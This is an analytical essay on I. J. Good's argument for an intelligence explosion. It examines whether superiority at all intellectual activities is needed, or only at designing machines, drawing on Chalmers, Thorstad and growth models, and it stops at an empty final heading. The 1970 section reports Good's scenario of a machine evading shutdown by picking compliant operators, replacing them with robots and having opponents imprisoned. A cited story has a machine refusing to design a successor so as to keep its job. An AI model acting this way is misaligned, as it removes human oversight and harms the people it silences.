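# The generality premise in I. J. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion

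## What Good argued in 1965

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical rapid rise in machine intelligence in which each generation of machines designs a more capable one. The classic argument for it comes from the British statistician Irving John Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at all intellectual activities. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines, and Good concluded that human intelligence would end up far behind.

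Good's argument makes two assumptions that are easy to confuse. The generality premise is that the machine is superior at all intellectual activities. The design premise is that it is superior at designing machines. An intelligence explosion consists of machines designing machines, so the design premise clearly matters, but it is much less clear what superiority at poetry or medicine contributes. If it contributes nothing, a design-only version of the argument, about a machine superior only at designing machines, should reach the same conclusion.

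The paper grew out of talks that Good gave in October 1962 and January 1963. Most of its fifty-odd pages discuss how brains store memories and meanings, and how an artificial neural network might do the same. The argument for an intelligence explosion takes up one paragraph near the start, in a section on what an ultraintelligent machine would be worth. Good expected the first one to be very expensive and wanted to explain why anybody should pay for it.

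### The paragraph in steps

In a piece on Gizmodo, James Barrat calls the paragraph "a simple and elegant proof". With its unstated steps added, the argument runs as follows.

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".
2. Designing machines is "one of these intellectual activities".
3. So an ultraintelligent machine far surpasses any person at designing machines.
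4. So it "could design even better machines".
5. Those machines design better ones in their turn, and so on. This is the "intelligence explosion", which according to Good would "unquestionably" follow.
6. Human intelligence "would be left far behind".
7. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore "the last invention that man need ever make", on condition that it is docile enough to tell people how to control it.

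Good doesn't state that the machine would be better than humans at design, presumably because he thought it obvious. He also doesn't state that the design step repeats, though the word "explosion" implies it. He comes closest in his introduction, where he remarks that ultraintelligent machines will design all the later machines. For the explosion he refers readers to three of his own earlier pieces, from 1951, 1959 and 1962, so the paragraph condenses something he had been saying for over a decade.

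### One instance of "all"

The inference to superiority at design is the simplest in the paragraph. Let S(x) mean "the machine far surpasses every person at activity x". By Good's definition, S(x) holds for every intellectual activity x. By the design premise, designing machines, d, is one of these activities, so S(d) follows. The inference uses only this one value of x, so the machine's superiority at chess, law or translation plays no part in it. Good would have reached the same line if he had simply supposed a machine for which S(d) holds. At this point generality only saves him from arguing separately that the machine would be good at design.

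The other universal in the definition, "any man however clever", is harder to give up. A machine that designed better than the average engineer but worse than the best would add nothing to what people can already do. Even Good's wording may be a little weak, since it compares the machine with individuals, whereas large machines are the work of many people over years. Good expected that many people would have to talk big, and others build small, before the first ultraintelligent machine reached the drawing board. A machine could surpass each designer individually without surpassing all of them working together. Good may have meant the word "far" to cover this difference, but he does not say so.

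"The design of machines" is also a broad activity, covering looms, radio receivers and electronic computers as well as machines that think. The argument works only if the machine is superior at designing machines of its own kind, not just looms. So the design-only version still assumes a fair amount of breadth within design, even if the machine is bad at everything else.

### Better than what?

Good's next phrase, "even better machines", does not specify what the machines are better than. The natural reading is that they are better than the ultraintelligent machine itself. This does not follow directly from the machine's superiority at design, because a machine could be better than every human designer and still be unable to design a machine better than itself.

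The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, fills the gap. A machine that is better than people at designing machines can design one that is better than any machine people can design. If people designed the first machine, it belongs among the machines people can design. It can therefore design one better than itself. In symbols, let h be the best machine that people can design, M₁ the first ultraintelligent machine and M₂ its successor:

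- M₁ is better at design than people are, so it can design an M₂ with M₂ > h.
- People designed M₁, so M₁ ≤ h.
- Hence M₂ > M₁.

The next round repeats the argument with M₁ in place of the human designers. M₁ designed M₂, and M₂ can design a machine better than any that M₁ can design, so M₂ can design a machine better than itself.

The argument depends on the condition that people designed the first machine. Good jokes in the same section that some whales might be ultraintelligent, because he had come across a figure that put the number of neurons in one whale brain at about three times that in a human brain. A whale that surpassed every human engineer could design something better than any human machine, but since people did not design whales, it would not follow that the whale could design something better than a whale.

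Good's expectations make this condition somewhat harder to meet. He thought that the first ultraintelligent machine would probably contain a very large artificial neural network, that it would learn from positive and negative reinforcement, and that teaching it would resemble teaching a child. People would choose the network's parameters by successive approximation, and much of the machine's ability would then come from its education. Chalmers's reasoning still holds if "design" covers the whole process by which people produced the machine, including training, and if the machine surpasses people at that whole process. A machine that drew better circuits but was no better at educating what it built would not meet the condition.

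"Better at design" is also ambiguous. A superior designer might produce the same machine faster or at lower cost, which could be worth a great deal but would not put M₂ above h. The argument needs a designer that produces better machines, which requires that better machines be possible. Good's definition guarantees a superior designer, but not that better machines are possible.

### Better at what?

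Suppose the first ultraintelligent machine designs a successor that is far better at translating Russian but only equally good at designing machines. The successor is better in an ordinary sense, but its designs will be no better than those the first machine could have produced, so the process stops after one generation. The process can repeat only if "better" includes "better at designing machines".

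Retellings tend to close this gap without mentioning it. Rough Type's *The last invention* changes Good's "better machines" to "smarter machines", and Chalmers writes throughout of more intelligent machines. Chalmers does at least state the needed link at the start, that a machine more intelligent than people will be better than they are at designing machines. Good (1962) had been more specific in an earlier essay, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*. There he proposed asking the machine for "a far more economical and larger machine", which at least specifies the respects in which the new machine should be better.

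This is the first place where generality might matter. If "better" means better at every intellectual activity, it again includes better at design, so the same inference works at every generation. Without generality, the argument needs an explicit premise that each machine is better than its designer at design in particular.

The word "all" helps the argument less than it seems to, though. Good's definition describes only the first machine. Even if that machine is superior at everything, it does not follow that its successor will be better still at everything, or even at design. Both versions of the argument therefore need an explicit assumption about the successors, and the main effect of "all" is to make that assumption easy to overlook. The assumption only has to cover design. If each generation is better than the last at designing designers, the sequence continues even if its members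 are bad at other activities, such as chess.

Machines could keep improving on their designers without causing an explosion. If each gain is half the size of the one before, the total stays below twice the first gain, however many generations there are. Good says an explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but he does not address the size or pace of the gains. In a note to his 1962 essay, he explained that by "explosive" development in science he meant development far faster than had ever occurred in any science. The 1965 paragraph gives no reason to expect that speed. Superiority at other activities might affect the pace indirectly, for example if a machine that understood physics found better components, but Good does not make that argument here.

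### "Left far behind" and "the last invention"

The closing lines of the paragraph are about more than design. "The intelligence of man" covers everything people do with their minds, and "the last invention" presumably covers new drugs as well as new computers. A series of machines superior only at designing machines would leave people far behind only in that task. For the series to extend to medicine or mathematics, one of its machines would have to design a machine that is good at them. Perhaps it could, but that is an additional claim, which Good did not need to make.

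Given the generality premise, two of Good's conclusions follow without an intelligence explosion. By definition, an ultraintelligent machine far surpasses every person at every intellectual activity, so human intelligence is far behind as soon as the machine is switched on, before it has designed anything. Inventing is an intellectual activity, so the machine is also better at that than any person, and people have no further need to invent. In his concluding section, Good instead writes that the machine will be the last necessary invention "since it will lead to" an intelligence explosion. That argument is open to him, but his definition makes it unnecessary. With generality, the explosion only extends a lead the machines already have. If the first machine surpassed people only at designing machines, whether machines left human intelligence behind would depend entirely on the explosion and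 on what the later machines turned out to be good at.

Good also relies on the definition when he estimates the machine's value. He cites an estimate by C. F. Carter that the economist John Maynard Keynes was worth at least £100,000 million to the world, and reasons that an ultraintelligent machine is worth far more "by definition", perhaps a million times as much. He adds that the value could be positive or negative, because the human race might become redundant. The machine is worth more than Keynes by definition only because "all the intellectual activities" includes economics. A machine superior only at design would not be worth more by definition, because its value would depend on what it designed.

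Good also requires that the machine be docile enough to explain how people can keep it under control, a condition that comes just after the point where Chalmers's quotation of the paragraph stops. To meet it, the machine must be able to work out how people could control such a machine and be willing to tell them. Generality covers the ability, if working this out counts as an intellectual activity, but nothing in the definition covers the willingness, so Good had to add it as a proviso. A machine superior only at design might be willing to explain itself but do it poorly.

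### The forecast that there will be such a machine

Good defines a term when he writes "Let an ultraintelligent machine be defined as", and everything he derives from that definition is conditional: if such a machine existed, it could design better ones. Concluding that an intelligence explosion will happen requires a separate reason to think that somebody will build the machine.

In his conclusions, which he presents as primarily his own opinions, Good forecasts that it is "more probable than not" that an ultraintelligent machine will exist within the twentieth century. He is more confident about the step from the machine to the explosion, for which he uses the word "unquestionably". The two passages are some 45 pages apart, but the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, quotes them with only an ellipsis between them, which makes the forecast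 look like part of the argument. Chalmers treats the two claims separately. His first premise is that there will be a machine more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and he says that this "needs independent support". Good's reasoning supports only the second premise, that such a machine would lead to one far more intelligent still.

Good does give some reasons for the forecast. He put the human cortex at about five billion neurons, each with thousands of synapses, and expected large computers to reach a billion pulses a second by about 1980. Their components would then be perhaps a million times faster than the brain's, although he thought the machine would probably also need to match the brain's massive parallelism. Simulating all of a person's neurons might cost a hundred billion dollars, at ten dollars a neuron. He doubted that anyone would put up even £100 million before seeing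 the machine, but he hoped that people and computers working closely together would achieve enough by 1980 to attract large grants.

Good reveals the generality premise most clearly in his reply to B. V. Bowden, who had said on British television that there was no point in building a machine with the intelligence of a man, because the usual method of making human brains is easier. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary attainments would be uneconomical, but thought it "fairly probable" that if one could be built, doubling the cost would give ultraintelligence. He assumes that the machine would match people in every intellectual activity and that extra money would improve it in all of them. He gives no argument for this, and doubling the cost could just as well produce a machine that surpasses people in some activities and stays ordinary in others.

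The twentieth century ended without an ultraintelligent machine, which counts against Good's date but doesn't affect his conditional claim. Every ultraintelligent machine is superior at designing machines, but a machine could be superior at designing machines without being ultraintelligent. A machine with superior design ability, whether or not it is ultraintelligent, is therefore at least as likely to exist by any given date as an ultraintelligent one, and probably a good deal likelier. The word "all" in Good's definition makes the machine harder to build, although it also makes his conclusion easy to reach.

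### Designing a successor and redesigning oneself

Good's paragraph is about a machine that designs other machines, but many people now remember it as an argument about a machine that rewrites itself. For example, *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) describes Good's machine as "redesigning itself faster and more effectively than human engineers could". It also quotes the phrase "far beyond the human level in all respects" as coming from page 33 of Good's paper, but the phrase does not appear in the section on ultraintelligent machines that begins on that page.

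Good mentions self-improvement only once in that section, as a fallback. He cites a science fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it does not want to lose its job. He replies that this difficulty could be overcome, since the machine could gradually improve itself "out of all recognition, by acquiring new equipment". In his 1962 essay he gives much the same answer about a selfish machine, which could improve itself "by becoming larger". In both cases the machine improves by adding to itself, and Good does not describe it as studying and replacing its own design.

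The story shows a gap in Good's argument between "could design" and "would then be". A machine that can design a better one may not do so, and Chalmers accordingly writes that the sequence follows if every machine does what it is capable of doing. Self-improvement removes one motive for refusing, because a machine that upgrades itself is not replaced.

The distinction also affects what would count as evidence. El Louadi objects that, as of November 2025, no architecture had shown sustained and autonomous self-improvement. This objection applies more to the retelling than to Good's argument, because a machine that never altered itself but designed a different machine that was better at design would fit Good's paragraph. The distinction matters for generality too, because a designer and its product need not have the same abilities. A machine superior only at design might design a successor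 with a much wider range of abilities, so later machines need not be narrow just because the first one is.

On either account, somebody has to build what the machine has designed. Unlike design, manufacturing is mostly not an intellectual activity, so a machine superior at all intellectual activities might still be unable to build its successor. Good's cost estimates suggest how much this could matter. "Acquiring new equipment" also requires a supplier.

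### Machines that surpass people at some things only

Good discusses machines of uneven ability in the same section. He writes that until an ultraintelligent machine arrives, people and machines in very close partnership may perform the best intellectual feats. The machine is faster and more accurate at routine calculation, and the person is more imaginative. He thought a chess player could already use a computer effectively as a kind of rough paper. But he considered the border between imagination and routine movable, because much of the imagination in chess can become routine, and many ideas that take imagination in an amateur are routine for a master.

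Good treats such machines as an intermediate stage and does not ask whether one of them could start an explosion by itself. He never considers a machine that is superior only at designing machines. His 1962 essay comes closer in a passage on what to hope for if machine intelligence has a limit, but the machines it describes are good at information retrieval and similar work, not at design.

Good may have thought that skill at design would come with other abilities. He held that the first ultraintelligent machine would have to handle ordinary language very well, or learn to, so that its instructor could teach it quickly and it could later teach the instructor. He also thought it "very possible" that natural languages, or something like them, are an essential ingredient of scientific imagination. If so, a machine able to design ultraintelligent machines would need a command of language, and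 it would have some breadth whether or not anyone assumed it. This is a reason to expect a fairly broad machine, but a much weaker reason to expect one that surpasses every person at everything, since a machine could have both language and scientific imagination and still be a mediocre economist.

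## Good's other statements of the argument

Good cites three of his earlier pieces for the intelligence explosion: a 1951 book review, a 1959 IBM research report and a 1962 book chapter. He sets a different requirement for the machine in each, and none of the three requirements is that it surpass people at everything.

### A machine that does its own programming

Good (1951), in *Reviews of Statistical and Economic Books*, discussed a book of lectures on computers by the physicist Douglas Hartree. Hartree had kept an open mind on whether machines would ever "think for themselves", that is, handle symbols in an unpredictable but useful way. Good replied that if future machines could do this, machines designed before 1948 presumably could too, given a suitable programme and some random numbers in the store. He then proposed that a machine would probably go from being a person's intellectual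 inferior to their superior "if the machine could do its own programming".

Good does not explain why mastering programming, a single activity, would be enough. His remark about the older machines suggests a reason. If the abilities of a general-purpose computer depend on its programme, a computer that writes its own programmes can give itself any ability that a programme can provide. On this reading, the machine's generality results from its skill at programming. The sentence can also be read more weakly, with self-programming as only a sign that the machine has already become cleverer than people.

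In the review, Good says only that such a machine could become "a modern oracle". He doesn't mention an explosion or a machine that designs another machine. But in 1962 he cited the review in the note explaining the word "explosive", so by then he evidently regarded the threshold as an early form of the argument.

### A machine that is "good enough"

Good first described the explosion in a lecture at IBM in December 1958. The lecture, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959), is mostly about the perceptron, an early artificial neural network devised by the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt. Near the end, Good supposes that people have designed a machine that is "good enough", at a cost of perhaps $100 million, and can then use it to design an even better one. At this point, he says, an "explosion" will clearly occur, machines will take over all the problems of science and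 technology, and nobody will need to work.

Good does not say what the machine must be good enough for, but the sentence makes sense only if the machine is good enough to design one better than itself. A machine no cleverer than its human designers could do this if it could improve their design a little. The speed of electronic components might be why he expected the machine to cause an explosion when its human designers had not.

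This version avoids a difficulty in the 1965 paragraph, where it takes an extra argument to get from "better than people at design" to "able to design something better than itself". In 1959 Good assumes the ability directly. Suppose that a number q measures how good a machine is, and let f(q) be the quality of the best machine that a machine of quality q can design. Good's assumption is then that there is some level c such that f(q) > q for every machine at or above c. If the first machine has quality q₁ ≥ c, then:

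- q₂ = f(q₁) > q₁ ≥ c, so the second machine is also good enough;
- q₃ = f(q₂) > q₂, and so on for every later machine.

This version of the argument does not depend on generality. The number q could measure skill at design alone, which is easier to make sense of because no single number obviously measures skill at everything. The weak point is the assumption that f(q) > q at every level above c. Good does not discuss the possibility that each improvement is harder to find than the last, in which case a machine able to improve on the first design might be unable to improve on the tenth.

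Good introduces generality afterwards, when the machines take over "all the problems of science and technology". Skill at designing machines does not guarantee skill at chemistry, and he gives no argument connecting the two. He may have thought none was needed, because the lecture is about artificial brains and he probably expected a brain that could design machines to be capable of other things. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (lukeprog, 2012), a timeline of early arguments posted on the forum Less Wrong, describes the passage as a mechanism for getting from "artificial general intelligence" to machine takeover. This description makes generality part of the starting condition, whereas Good had written only "good enough".

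The mathematician John von Neumann had described a similar threshold in lectures at the University of Illinois in December 1949. In the passage lukeprog quotes, he says there is "a critical size" below which the synthesis of automata is "degenerative". He had explained the year before that automata at this low level can produce only less complicated ones. Above the critical size, synthesis "if properly arranged, can become explosive", with each automaton producing others "more complex and of higher potentialities than itself". In the notation above, f(q) < q below the threshold and f(q) > q above it.

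Von Neumann's q measures complexity, and he does not compare the automaton with people. The automaton must be able to construct other automata but need not be good at anything else. In lukeprog's view, von Neumann "came very close to articulating the idea of intelligence explosion". How close he came depends on whether greater complexity brings greater intelligence, and a more complex machine can easily be less intelligent. Von Neumann also claims less than Good, saying only that the process can become explosive.

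Good also uses the phrase "the critical size" in his 1958 lecture, without explaining it or crediting anyone. He thought a mechanical brain would probably not be "really useful" until it was near that size, so people would have very little time between having no very good machine and having a great many excellent ones. He therefore favoured simulating intelligence on general-purpose computers, which would lengthen the transition and give people a chance to adapt.

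If Good was right, machines would become able to design other machines at about the same time as they became able to do other valuable work, so the difference between a general machine and one superior only at design would hardly matter in practice. But this was a guess, and in 1962 he described machines that would be extremely useful but unable to start an intelligence explosion.

### A "baby Newton"

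The 1962 chapter contains Good's most detailed account of how people might get the first machine. Good proposes the following steps:

1. Build or program a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. He considers this the main problem, because evolution took billions of years to produce a human baby and spent only a million of them on the human form.
2. At many times the expense, build one with the latent intelligence of a baby.
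3. For a small percentage more, reach "the baby Newton and better".
4. Educate the machine and teach it its own construction.
5. Ask it to design a larger and much more economical machine.

Good remarks that the lizard is "totally unable to play draughts", although computers already could when he wrote. He evidently wanted a capacity to learn rather than a collection of separate skills, and he expected more money and a bigger artificial brain to increase that capacity. This kind of generality is weaker than in 1965, because the baby Newton has hardly any skills when switched on, and even the adult Newton did not far surpass everyone at everything.

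The 1962 and 1965 versions also differ in where the machine gets its skill at design. In the 1965 version the skill follows from a definition, whereas in the 1962 version people teach the machine how it works and then ask it for something better. The teaching gives a reason why the machine would know how to begin, but it doesn't show that the machine would succeed, because a pupil who understands a design as well as the teachers do may still be unable to improve on it. Good may have meant "and better" to cover this, or he may again have been relying on the speed of electronic components.

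Good considers one objection to the idea that a larger machine would be better. A brain with more than a certain number of neurons might be impossible to organise and so become "mentally unbalanced", just as businesses and countries can grow too large. That would explain why genius seems close to madness and why people are not more intelligent than they are. Good prefers to explain the first by the maltreatment that geniuses and madmen often suffer in their youth, and the second by the possibility that a human with a much larger head would be top-heavy. If the objection were correct, f(q) would stop exceeding q at some size, however many things the machine was good at. Good also reports R. A. Fairthorne's warning that experiments with small artificial neural networks may be very misleading about large ones.

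The explosion in this chapter is an "explosive development in science", with medicine making "giant strides every month". Good had promised an equally broad result in 1959, but he supports it better here, because an educated baby Newton could study medicine itself. Many such machines might speed up science considerably before any of them had designed a successor, so in this version generality could lead to the result without machines designing machines.

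### A ceiling on machine intelligence

Good conceded in the same chapter that his expectations might be wrong and that people might have to settle for machines that were "merely fantastically useful" for information retrieval and other work that combines a little intelligence with an immense memory. These machines would still do many kinds of work. They would translate languages and write music and poetry at great speed, and they would almost certainly transform scientific research and trading. Most of their writing and music would seem uninspired by the standards of gifted people.

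Good expected no intelligence explosion from machines like these. By his own account, then, breadth is not sufficient, since a machine could be useful in a dozen fields and still be unable to design a better machine. He treats the limit on machine ability as if it were the same in every field. If the limit were low for poetry but high for machine design, the version of the argument that requires only design ability could still work.

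Good thought that if there were a ceiling, the main hope of explosive progress would be specially bred men and women of unprecedented genius, who might then find a way for machines to get past it. He thought it "odds on" that no ceiling exists, but gave no reason for those odds.

A bracketed paragraph signed "A. Ed.", presumably by one of Good's associate editors, follows his text. The editor doubts that high intelligence always brings quick progress, because some problems might occupy even an excellent machine for a very long time. The editor's example is psychical research, which many of the best scientists had studied for decades without decisive progress. The editor adds that human scientists might keep an advantage in some very difficult fields, because they can get clues from experiences "not translatable into machine language".

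If the editor is right about even one such field, and people stay ahead of machines in it, no machine can meet Good's 1965 definition, which allows no exceptions. A machine could still be the world's best designer of machines. The objection therefore counts against the generality premise but not against the design-only version, unless such clues also matter in designing machines. It is also unclear how many experiences would need translating, since Good's machine would learn partly by demonstration and conversation and so would have some experiences of its own.

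### The 1965 definition and the 1970 paper

The table sets Good's versions side by side.

| Version | What the machine needs at the start | What follows | Where generality comes in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1951 | The ability to do its own programming | It becomes a person's intellectual superior | Absent from the condition |
| Good, 1959 | To be "good enough" to design a better machine | An "explosion", after which machines do all of science and technology | Part of the result |
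| Good, 1962 | The learning capacity of a "baby Newton", an education, and knowledge of its own construction | An explosive development in science | Part of the starting point |
| Good, 1965 | Superiority at all intellectual activities | An intelligence explosion | Part of the definition |

Good does not comment on these differences, and by citing the older pieces in 1965 he implies that they make the same point. He may not have changed his mind. He gave the first of the talks behind the 1965 paper in the year the chapter came out, so hardly any time separates the baby Newton from the ultraintelligent machine. He may have chosen the broader definition because it suited his estimate of the machine's value.

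In *Some future social repercussions of computers*, Good (1970) returned to the ultraintelligent machine. He referred to a previously published argument for expecting it within a few decades and proposed an association to deal with its dangers.

Generality matters a good deal to those dangers. In a passage that lukeprog quotes from the paper, Good rejects the suggestion that people could be ready to switch off the power. The machine could recommend its own operators, choosing older men who would not worry about losing their jobs, and later replace them with robots. It could also have its opponents ridiculed and, if necessary, imprisoned. All of this takes an understanding of people and politics, which superiority at designing machines would not supply. In 1982 Good raised the possibility of building an ultraintelligent machine first and then asking it to solve the problems of philosophy,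 which also requires a machine that is good at more than design.

### Minsky on self-improvement

Marvin Minsky, a professor of electrical engineering at MIT, published a version in 1966 that requires less at the start than Good's baby Newton, because the program need not surpass people at anything beforehand. Once people have devised programs with "a genuine capacity for self-improvement", he wrote, "a rapid evolutionary process will begin". Minsky expected intelligence to emerge during this process. As the machine improves itself and its model of itself, people will begin to see the phenomena they associate with consciousness, intuition and "'intelligence' itself".

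Minsky's claim depends heavily on the word "genuine". Programs that learned to play better draughts already existed, and they had not started any such process. Good drew a distinction in his 1958 lecture that may help. He said that an organisation learns if it uses experience to improve its procedure for reaching an aim. In "type II" learning, it also improves its method of modifying that procedure, and higher types continue the series. A draughts program that adjusts its play by a fixed method has only ordinary learning, so perhaps genuine self-improvement begins at type II. Even then, a program could keep improving its methods of learning draughts without ever doing anything else. Minsky needs a further reason why self-improvement would spread to other activities. He may intend the machine's model of itself to provide one, but he does not spell it out.

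In the longer extract in the essay *The Mind of the Machine*, Minsky adds that it is unreasonable to think machines could become "nearly as intelligent as we are and then stop". A limit exactly at the human level would be a coincidence. But in 1962 Good had considered a ceiling well below the level of gifted people, and Minsky's remark gives no reason to rule that out.

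## A machine superior only at designing machines

Suppose that engineers build a machine that designs machines better than any person but is mediocre or useless at everything else, including chess, law and medicine. Chalmers comes close to describing such a machine when he says that the process leading to superintelligence need not start at the human level. He says that a system with much lower overall intelligence would be enough if it could improve itself or design better systems, but that it is not obvious that there will be any such system. His theoretical example is the Gödel machine, a self-improving program that the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described in 2003 and that nobody had implemented when Chalmers was writing.

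Whether the later machines would also become good at medicine or diplomacy is a separate question. The design-only version of the argument could be right about design even if they never did, provided that design ability itself grows explosively.

### Whether design ability would run away

For an intelligence explosion to happen, the machine's skill must extend beyond looms and jet engines to machines that design machines, and the gains in design ability must not shrink too quickly.

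Computer chips are a borderline case. A machine that designed only chips could run on its own products and so work faster, but it would not become more skilled. Chalmers calls this a "speed explosion" and treats it as logically independent of an intelligence explosion. If speed doubles every two years of the designer's working time, and the designer always runs on the newest chips, successive doublings take two years, one year, six months and so on, so infinitely many fit into four years. The laws of physics would end the process before then. The last designer's designs would be no better than those the first could have produced with more time.

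The outcome for design ability itself depends on the size of the gains. If the first machine has an ability of 1 and each generation is 10% better at design than the last, ability after n generations is 1.1ⁿ. It is about 10.8 after 25 generations and first exceeds 100 after 49. Chalmers suggests a hundredfold increase as a possible threshold for superintelligence and points out that the gains only have to continue until they reach it.

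If the gains instead halve each generation (10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on), ability grows by a factor of 1.1 × 1.05 × 1.025 × …, which levels off near 1.21. Every machine in this series is better than its designer, but the total improvement over infinitely many generations is only about what two generations of steady 10% gains would produce.

Other patterns fall between these two. If each generation's gain is 10% divided by the number of the generation (10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% and so on), design ability grows without limit, but too slowly to be called an explosion. It takes about 620 generations to double and about six billion to reach ten times its starting level.

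| Generations | Gains of 10% every time | Gains of 10%, 5%, 2.5%, … | Gains of 10%, 5%, 3.3%, … |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.61 | 1.21 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 2.59 | 1.21 | 1.33 |
| 25 | 10.8 | 1.21 | 1.45 |
| 50 | 117 | 1.21 | 1.56 |

A machine's abilities outside design affect these outcomes only if they change the size of the gains. Even if a machine surpassed people at everything, each improvement in its designs could be half the size of the last, while a machine that could only design could keep gaining 10% each time.

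The percentages depend on how we measure design ability. Chalmers notes that if his argument succeeds on one scale of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on another, perhaps a logarithmic one. He therefore asks for a scale that agrees reasonably well with intuitive judgements. Likewise, a tenfold gain in design ability is interesting only if it makes a large difference to the machines the designer can produce.

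### Thorstad's objections to the growth assumption

The assumption behind steady gains is what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. The design-only version needs the same assumption with "design ability" in place of "intelligence". The philosopher David Thorstad (2024) argues against this assumption in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. He grants, for the sake of argument, that general intelligence is a coherent notion and that machines may come near the human level of it, but he still thinks an intelligence explosion unlikely, so his objections apply to both a general machine and a design-only machine.

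Thorstad first points out how much growth the hypothesis requires. At 2% a year, intelligence would take almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold, and even if it doubled every two years, it would take 20 years. Defenders usually expect much faster growth that lasts until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He considers this an extraordinary claim, one with a low prior probability, and asks for correspondingly strong evidence.

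He then gives reasons to expect the gains to shrink. Good ideas become harder to find once the easy ones have been found. In the 1950s, every billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States, and by the 2000s to less than one. Hardware capacity kept doubling every two years from 1971 to 2014, as Moore's law predicts, only because companies put in far more labour and capital while research productivity fell by a factor of eighteen. Thorstad argues that the difficulty comes from the problems themselves and would remain if machines replaced the human researchers. Physical limits add to the difficulty. The transistors in the best circuits were already only about ten times as wide as an atom, and new factories take time, money and energy to build.

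His last objection is that large increases in computing power bring much smaller increases in performance. The number of transistors in the best circuits rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. Thorstad cites a survey by Thompson and colleagues that covered chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. In each field, computing power grew exponentially while performance improved only linearly.

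The objection about ideas is probably the most serious for a design-only machine, but it is incomplete. Better designers get through more work, so the outcome depends on whether their ability grows faster than the difficulty of improving it further. Suppose every doubling of design ability makes the next doubling take 1.5 times as much work. The improved machine works twice as fast, so each doubling takes three quarters as long as the last. If the first takes a year, ten doublings take less than four years. If each doubling instead takes three times as much work as the last, ten take about 113 years. Ideas become harder to find in both cases, but progress slows only in the second. The history of Moore's law fits this reply fairly well, since steady growth continued while productivity fell. People supplied the extra effort then, whereas in an intelligence explosion the improved machines would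 supply it.

The evidence about performance also depends on the scale used. In chess, a lead of 400 Elo points corresponds to odds of about ten to one. If a program gains 400 points every decade, its rating rises linearly, but its odds against its earlier versions grow exponentially. This weakens the objection but does not establish the opposite, because a high chess rating does not help anyone design a better chess program.

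In *Rebooting the Singularity*, Kirk-Giannini and Davidson (2025) reply to critics such as Thorstad by distinguishing a weak version of the singularity hypothesis from a strong one. They argue that the weak version is much easier to defend and nearly as worrying for AI safety. They also defend the strong version, using evidence about progress in machine learning and a mathematical model of when strong growth would occur. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* concedes more to the critics. It calls the most extreme scenarios highly improbable, but finds it credible that self-improvement could change AI systems' abilities enough in a short time to matter for safety.

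Thorstad argues only that defenders of an intelligence explosion haven't made the case for it, not that one is impossible, and he is persuasive that Chalmers hasn't. Chalmers supports the proportionality thesis by comparing the computer pioneer Alan Turing with an average human. He says that a relatively small difference in their design capacity separated designing a computer from designing "nothing of importance". Thorstad replies that this is a single case, from a time when the easy discoveries were still available. He also accuses Chalmers of confusing intelligence with design capacity, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing computers.

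The design-only version avoids this confusion because it refers only to design capacity, but Turing's case no longer supports it. This version requires that a somewhat better designer produce a machine that is itself a somewhat better designer, which Turing's case doesn't show. As Thorstad notes, it is not obvious that the machines Turing designed had any design capacity at all, or that the gap between Turing and an average person was small. Economists and AI researchers have since tried to estimate the returns to AI research, and their estimates are better evidence than a comparison between two people.

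### What designing a machine involves

The thought experiment so far assumes that design can be separated from other intellectual activities. Chess can be separated from them because it has fixed rules and an agreed way of winning, but designing a machine involves several activities that are also part of other intellectual work. The designer has to choose an aim, such as what the next machine should do better and what can be sacrificed for it. It also has to form hypotheses about what would help, test them by experiment, and judge whether an apparent improvement is real or only luck.

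Good described the work in much the same way. He expected even the design philosophy to come from "speculation, theory, and experiment", with the most speculation in the early stages. He thought that designing the first ultraintelligent machine would require a better understanding of the human brain, human thought, or both. To say anything useful about the design, he had to discuss subjects as varied as communication, the meaning of words, the recall of memories and the probability of events that have never occurred. He declined to guess what principles later machines would devise, so he evidently expected them to produce new theory as well as apply existing theory.

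Judging the result is especially hard when the product is itself a designer. An engineer can run a new engine on a test bench, but fully testing a designer means testing what it designs, and if that is another designer, its designs have to be tested too. In practice the machine would have to rely on shorter tests and recognise when a high score on them was misleading.

If the machine cannot speed up some small part of this work, that part limits how much faster the whole can go. Suppose that a machine does 90% of the design work 50 times faster than people, while the other 10% continues at human speed. A project that used to take 100 days now takes 11.8, with 1.8 for the machine's part and 10 for the rest, so it is about 8.5 times faster. Even if the machine did its part instantly, the project would still take 10 days, so it could never be more than 10 times faster. Thorstad makes the same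 point about the components of an algorithm, crediting the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues, and concludes that a single bottleneck is enough to slow growth.

The bottleneck also affects later generations. If the next machine does its 90% ten times faster again, at 500 times human speed, the whole project speeds up by only 16%. Another tenfold improvement adds 1.6%, and the one after that 0.16%. The project's overall speed levels off even though the machine keeps getting faster at most of the work. A gap in the machine's abilities can therefore produce diminishing returns even when good ideas don't become harder to find.

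The project would take longer if a machine that was mediocre at the remaining work did it instead of people. If the machine did the last 10% at a tenth of human speed, that part alone would take 100 days, and the whole project would take slightly longer than it took people. Weakness at one task can also reduce quality. Thorstad suggests an analogy with the economist Michael Kremer's O-ring model, in which the components of growth multiply instead of adding up. If a design has ten steps that must all succeed, and the machine performs nine perfectly but fails at the tenth half the time, half its designs are useless.

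So a machine superior at the whole of design needs a wide range of abilities. "Only design" is still a coherent restriction, because the machine could be hopeless at poetry, diplomacy or medical diagnosis. But it would have to resemble a very good research scientist with no other talents, rather than a specialist like a chess program.

It is less clear whether anyone could build such a machine. Chalmers, discussing AI systems with deliberately limited capacities, says that the best path to intelligence may be through general intelligence, in which case such systems might not be feasible. If they are feasible, he expects any intelligence explosion involving them to be "correspondingly limited". A defender of the design-only version who cares only about design would not object to that limit.

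### Using people, tests and tools

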